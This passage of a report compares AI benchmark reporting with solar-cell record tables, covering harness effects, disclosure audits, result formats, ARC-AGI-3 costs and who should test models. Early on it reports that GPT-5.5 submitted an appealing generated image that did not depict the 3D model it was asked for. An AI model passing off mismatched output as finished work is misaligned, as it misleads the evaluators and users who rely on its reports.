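| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
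| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models fairly well but made the new ones look two to three times as capable as they were. One reason is that it had trouble operating professional software. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that the picture didn't depict that model. The models also keep changing. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

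The shares of work, w_j, are uncertain too. Some developers in METR's second trial said that AI had changed which tasks they attempted, whereas a better solar panel doesn't change the weather. A forecast based on last year's mix of tasks could therefore miss much of AI's benefit, or count savings on tasks that people no longer do.

A solar panel that delivers 65% of its rated power still supplies useful electricity, but an AI-written report that meets 65% of its requirements may be worthless until someone corrects it. The calculation would also have to include the time needed for corrections, which depends on who makes them. For now, a company that wants to know how a model will perform has to test it on its own work, as Epoch did, and repeat the test when the model changes.

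## Could AI benchmarks adopt solar-style record tables?

An AI benchmark could publish a solar-style record table now. ARC Prize already provides most of the details needed for GPT-6 Astra's rows, but few other AI scores come with this much information. Choosing the standard conditions would be harder, because AI companies don't agree on which harness is normal, while solar laboratories can all refer to the same sunlight.

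### What benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe trying to cite one model's score on SWE-bench Verified. They found two reported scores about ten points apart, measured with different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading they still weren't sure which to use.

In May 2026 they audited the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, usually with tools. The other four are older tests in which a model answers each question. They scored each paper on five subjects, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

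| Subject | Average, eight agent benchmarks | Average, four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Inference cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Kinds and numbers of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All subjects | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, dollars or time spent on inference. One of them, AgentBench, gave an approximate number of calls to the model. The auditor scored this zero but called it a borderline case. Without usage figures, a reader can't tell whether a score came from one attempt at each task or from the best of a thousand.

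No agent paper fully identified its harness either. Testers often package their software for others to download and run, but the package's name can later point to a newer version. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore want papers to give a digest, a code computed from the package's contents that changes whenever the contents do.

Their own figures contradict their suggestion that the harness requirement, which doesn't apply to the older tests, pulls down the average for agent papers. The agent papers did better on the harness than on the other subjects combined, so leaving it out would lower the average slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36.

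The audit is small, and one person scored each paper once. It also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't show what companies disclose when they announce a score today. But its results fit those of *BetterBench*, an earlier and larger assessment in which Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) examined 24 benchmarks and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate.

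Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They recommend that the harness automatically save the test conditions to a file after every run, because a reviewer can't recover details that nobody wrote down. A leaderboard could then require this file with each score and group results that share a benchmark version and a harness, much like the separate tables for solar cells.

### STREAM: a checklist for safety reports

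*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts. Its items include the number of questions, the exact model version, the safety features in use, the number of runs and any results under other conditions.

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. Benchmark keepers could do the same for conditions that they can't publish without revealing hidden tasks.

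*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other methods testers use to get the best performance from a model. All three reports predate STREAM, so the exercise doesn't show whether the companies have since adopted it.

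One of the tests asks models to find problems in virology experiments. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but readers couldn't have known that the easier format might hide an improvement.

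### Every Eval Ever: a common file format

Every Eval Ever is a standard file format for AI test results, with a public collection of results that anyone can add to. Batzner and colleagues give each run its own file, with fields for the tester, the model, the settings and the scoring rule. Contributors can leave unknown fields empty. Free software converts the output of three common testing programs into this format.

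The collection keeps conflicting results instead of choosing between them. Meta's LLaMA 65B model, for example, has scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% on the multiple-choice test MMLU because the testers used different harnesses.

The format also records exactly what a number measures. Perplexity, for instance, shows how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. If L is the model's total prediction error on the text, then

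$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

where N is the length of the text. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. For one Llama 2 model, the same total error gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Solar testers face a similar choice when they decide which area of a cell to count.

By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results, but many files are incomplete. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the maximum output length.

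Even so, the files can help researchers find errors. When Batzner and colleagues repeated some published tests, they found that one model's official score of zero came from empty answers. In their own run, the model gave real answers and scored slightly above zero.

### Evaluation Cards: warnings beside the score

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that adds warnings to results from the Every Eval Ever collection. The site is designed to show which settings are missing, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score and whether other reports disagree. A technical reader can see the missing settings by name, while a policymaker might see a sentence explaining that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model.

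The cards also show which set of questions a score comes from. For example, GPT-5's score of 99.4% "on MATH" comes from MATH-500, one version of that benchmark.

Reuel and colleagues checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, and 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. They could compare a developer's report with an independent one for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The independent reports contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' reports contained none. Some of the missing settings may have appeared in the original documents without reaching the database.

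The EvalEval Coalition's live website, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now covers 134,652 combinations, and the share with at least one missing setting is lower, at 78%. Reporting may have improved, but the site also covers more results and may define a missing setting differently.

Researchers are using both the file format and the cards. But volunteers supplied much of the data by importing published results, so it is weaker evidence that AI companies have changed how they report scores.

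### Two rows for GPT-6 Astra

This specimen table gives Astra's two best-known scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the style of a solar record list:

| Score | Harness | Tools | Attempts | Budget | Cost | Test set | Tester | Date | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.7% | Standard, version unknown | None | One run, best of six effort levels | Maximum effort, token limit unknown | $26,098 | 55 semi-private games | ARC Prize | September 2026 (published), test date unknown | Unknown |
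| 99.9% | Provider Adapter, version unknown | None | One run, best of six effort levels | High effort, token limit unknown | $18,817 | 55 semi-private games | ARC Prize | September 2026 (published), test date unknown | Unknown |

The unknown fields are missing from ARC Prize's announcement, but ARC Prize could easily fill in some of them. It publishes its testing software and sets each model's token limit in a configuration file, so it could copy the software version and the limit into the table. The test date matters because a company can change the model it offers under a given name without telling anyone.

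Uncertainty is harder because each score comes from a single run. One part of it is the luck of which games are in the test. If every game counts equally and the 55 games are a random sample of possible ones, the standard error for a score p on n games is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.627 \times 0.373}{55}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. For the 99.9% score, the limit is about 0.4 points. A model may also play the same games better on one day than on another, and only repeated runs would show by how much. Five runs under each of these two conditions would cost about $225,000.

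### Choosing a standard harness

Solar researchers could base their standard on sunlight, which already existed. A benchmark harness is software that somebody has to write, and two programmers would write different ones. No measurement can show which harness should be the standard.

The solar standard is partly a choice. It sets the cell temperature at 25 °C, although panels on a sunny roof are usually hotter. Laboratories can still compare results because they all use the same values. A benchmark's maintainer can likewise choose one harness and use it for every model.

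That solves the problem for only one benchmark. One reference spectrum works for every one-sun cell, but a harness for puzzle games doesn't work for repairing software, so AI would need a standard harness for each kind of task. A harness can also favour one model. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Astra beat Claude Opus 5 by 30 points in one harness and lost by 8 in another. Solar researchers have a milder version of this problem, because NREL has to adjust the design of its six-junction cells to suit each spectrum.

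A record keeper also has to decide which other harnesses to allow. The Decoder explains that ARC Prize at first excluded custom harnesses because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the harness's developers. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. A sensible rule might be to accept a harness only if its developers finished it without seeing the test tasks, which is easier to enforce when the tasks are hidden.

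### If the special conditions are the normal ones

Concentrated sunlight is a niche use of solar cells, but memory and tools are ordinary features of AI products. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both use the two features behind the company's higher ARC-AGI-3 scores. OpenAI also says it previously traced low scores on another public benchmark to a generic harness that discarded its model's reasoning. If a table puts such features in a "special" class, readers may wrongly think the lower score without them describes the product they use.

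A table could give the two classes better names, such as "same harness for all" and "developer's own harness", so that neither sounds like the exception. A researcher comparing models would probably start with the shared harness, and a customer choosing a product might start with the developer's. Solar record keepers already accept that the better measure can depend on the purpose, as with masked and unmasked silicon cells.

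Scores from developers' own harnesses would still be hard to compare. The table would have to list whether each harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning, how it shortens old messages and which tools it provides.

### When the higher score costs less

Special conditions that raise a score don't always use more resources. The higher o3-preview score took about 172 times as much computation as the lower one, but Astra's 99.9% run cost 28% less than its 62.7% run. ARC Prize also found that the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast overall.

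The cost column prevents this misunderstanding, and it matters more in AI than it would in solar power. Solar efficiency is output divided by input, so the extra light a concentrator receives is counted as input. A benchmark score isn't divided by the computation used, so a developer may be able to raise it by spending more on computation.

Dividing the score by the cost would not fix this. Astra's 99.9% run scored about 5.3 points per $1,000. A weak model that scored 1% for $10 would get 100 points per $1,000 and appear far better. The table therefore needs to list both the score and the cost.

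### Tests that wear out

A solar-cell efficiency from 1989 still has a clear meaning, and physicists can calculate how much improvement is possible. AI tests don't stay useful as long. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed four models from three companies between 97.46% and 100%. Later models can't score above 100%, however much better they are.

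Test tasks, including semi-private ones, can also leak. ARC Prize watches for changes in the gap between public and semi-private scores and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

Record keepers can deal with part of this problem by starting a new table for each version of a test and running some models on both versions to show how the scores relate. Solar researchers did something similar when they updated their tables to a new reference spectrum. But testers can repeat an old test on an AI model only while its developer still offers it. An AI record table could keep its conditions clear for decades, but it couldn't show thirty years of progress on one scale as the solar tables do.

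The shared harness can keep a test useful for longer. The best score with the Standard harness in ARC Prize's December results was 81.2%, which leaves room for improvement.

### Curves of score against computation

A benchmark could publish a curve showing how a model's score changes with computation, instead of sorting results into classes. This would avoid arbitrary boundaries, such as a $10,000 limit that excludes a run costing slightly more. The curve would also show whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

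ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already plots score against cost and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning levels. According to a note on the page, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Applied strictly, this limit would exclude all 12 of Astra's runs.

The meaning of a curve depends on what the tester controls. McFadyen and colleagues controlled the number of tokens and counted the best answer so far, so their curves could never fall. ARC Prize controls the reasoning effort, and the cost depends on how the model plays. With the Standard harness, Astra's cheapest run had the highest score, and its most expensive run scored far lower. Someone who read this curve as the effect of spending more would wrongly conclude that spending more lowers Astra's score.

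Results plotted as curves still need to be separated into classes. Each of Astra's Provider Adapter runs cost less and scored higher than every Standard run. A single line through all 12 points would mix the effects of harness and reasoning effort, so each harness needs its own labelled line.

Classes therefore seem best for conditions with no natural order, such as the harness, the tools and the test set, and curves seem best for conditions that are amounts, such as tokens or dollars. Solar researchers do much the same. They put concentrator cells in their own class, and they can plot how one cell's efficiency changes with the number of suns.

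Curves are expensive, though. At retail prices, Astra's 12 runs cost about $358,500, compared with $44,900 for the two runs in the specimen table. A journalist would also have to choose which score on the curve to quote, and the company will usually prefer the highest. A benchmark's maintainer could decide in advance which point counts as the record, such as the best score within a fixed budget.

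### Who could run the tests?

Benchmark keepers are the obvious candidates because they already have the hidden tasks. Another possibility is independent evaluators such as SecureBio, which assesses biological risks and has tested models such as GPT-5.6 Sol before release. SecureBio follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and its own rules on independence and transparency.

Government institutes could also do this work, and the UK's AI Security Institute already tests advanced models. Other governments are working on shared methods. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explains how to design, run and debug automated tests. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to document their scoring measures, data and procedures. EU, French and Singaporean bodies have also contributed to the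 series that includes this document.

Test centres would first need to show that they get similar results. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. The comparison didn't allow for random variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a group of laboratories could test one model under identical conditions before any of them certified a record.

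Using several test centres for an AI benchmark risks exposing its hidden tasks, because each extra centre needs a copy and may send the tasks to the developer's computers again. Solar laboratories don't face this risk, since a manufacturer can send a cell to a second laboratory without making the test easier for future cells. Two or three centres for each benchmark might be enough to catch errors without exposing the tasks too widely.

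### Who would pay?

Governments could fund AI testing, as the US government funded NREL's measurement laboratory, which did not charge research groups. This would suit tests that inform public decisions, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Public funding may be harder to justify for a score that a company wants for an advertisement.

Developers could pay a fee instead. The fee would be small for a leading AI company, but a university group might not be able to afford even one run at Astra's prices. Fees also give a test centre a reason to please its customers, and a company could pay for several tests and publish only the best result.

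ARC Prize relies on donations but doesn't let its donors delay a result, and it publishes scores for new models within 30 days of their public release. A similar rule would help any test centre, however it is funded. Companies could also pay into a shared fund, so that no test centre depended on the company whose model it was testing.

### How many classes?

Every extra class creates another record to advertise. Suppose a benchmark has two harnesses, allows tools or forbids them, counts one attempt or five, and sets three budgets. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 classes. If five equally good companies enter all of them and each record is a matter of luck, the chance that a particular company holds at least one is

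$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{5}\right)^{24} \approx 99.5\%$$

With two classes, the chance would be 36%. The real figure for 24 classes would be lower, because a model that does well in one class tends to do well in others. But almost any large company could probably still find a record to advertise.

Solar power already has some of this problem, because newspapers sometimes report a record for one type of cell as a record for solar power in general. The efficiency tables limit the problem by restricting the number of notable exceptions.

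An AI record keeper could adopt a rule that a test condition gets its own class only if it changes scores substantially, several developers want to enter, and the difference can't be recorded as a number in an existing column. For ARC-AGI-3, this might mean separate classes for runs that use the shared harness, runs that use developers' memory features, and runs that use harnesses letting the model write and run code. Reasoning effort, tokens and cost would stay in the columns. A company could still claim the best score under $20,000, but it wouldn't count as a record.
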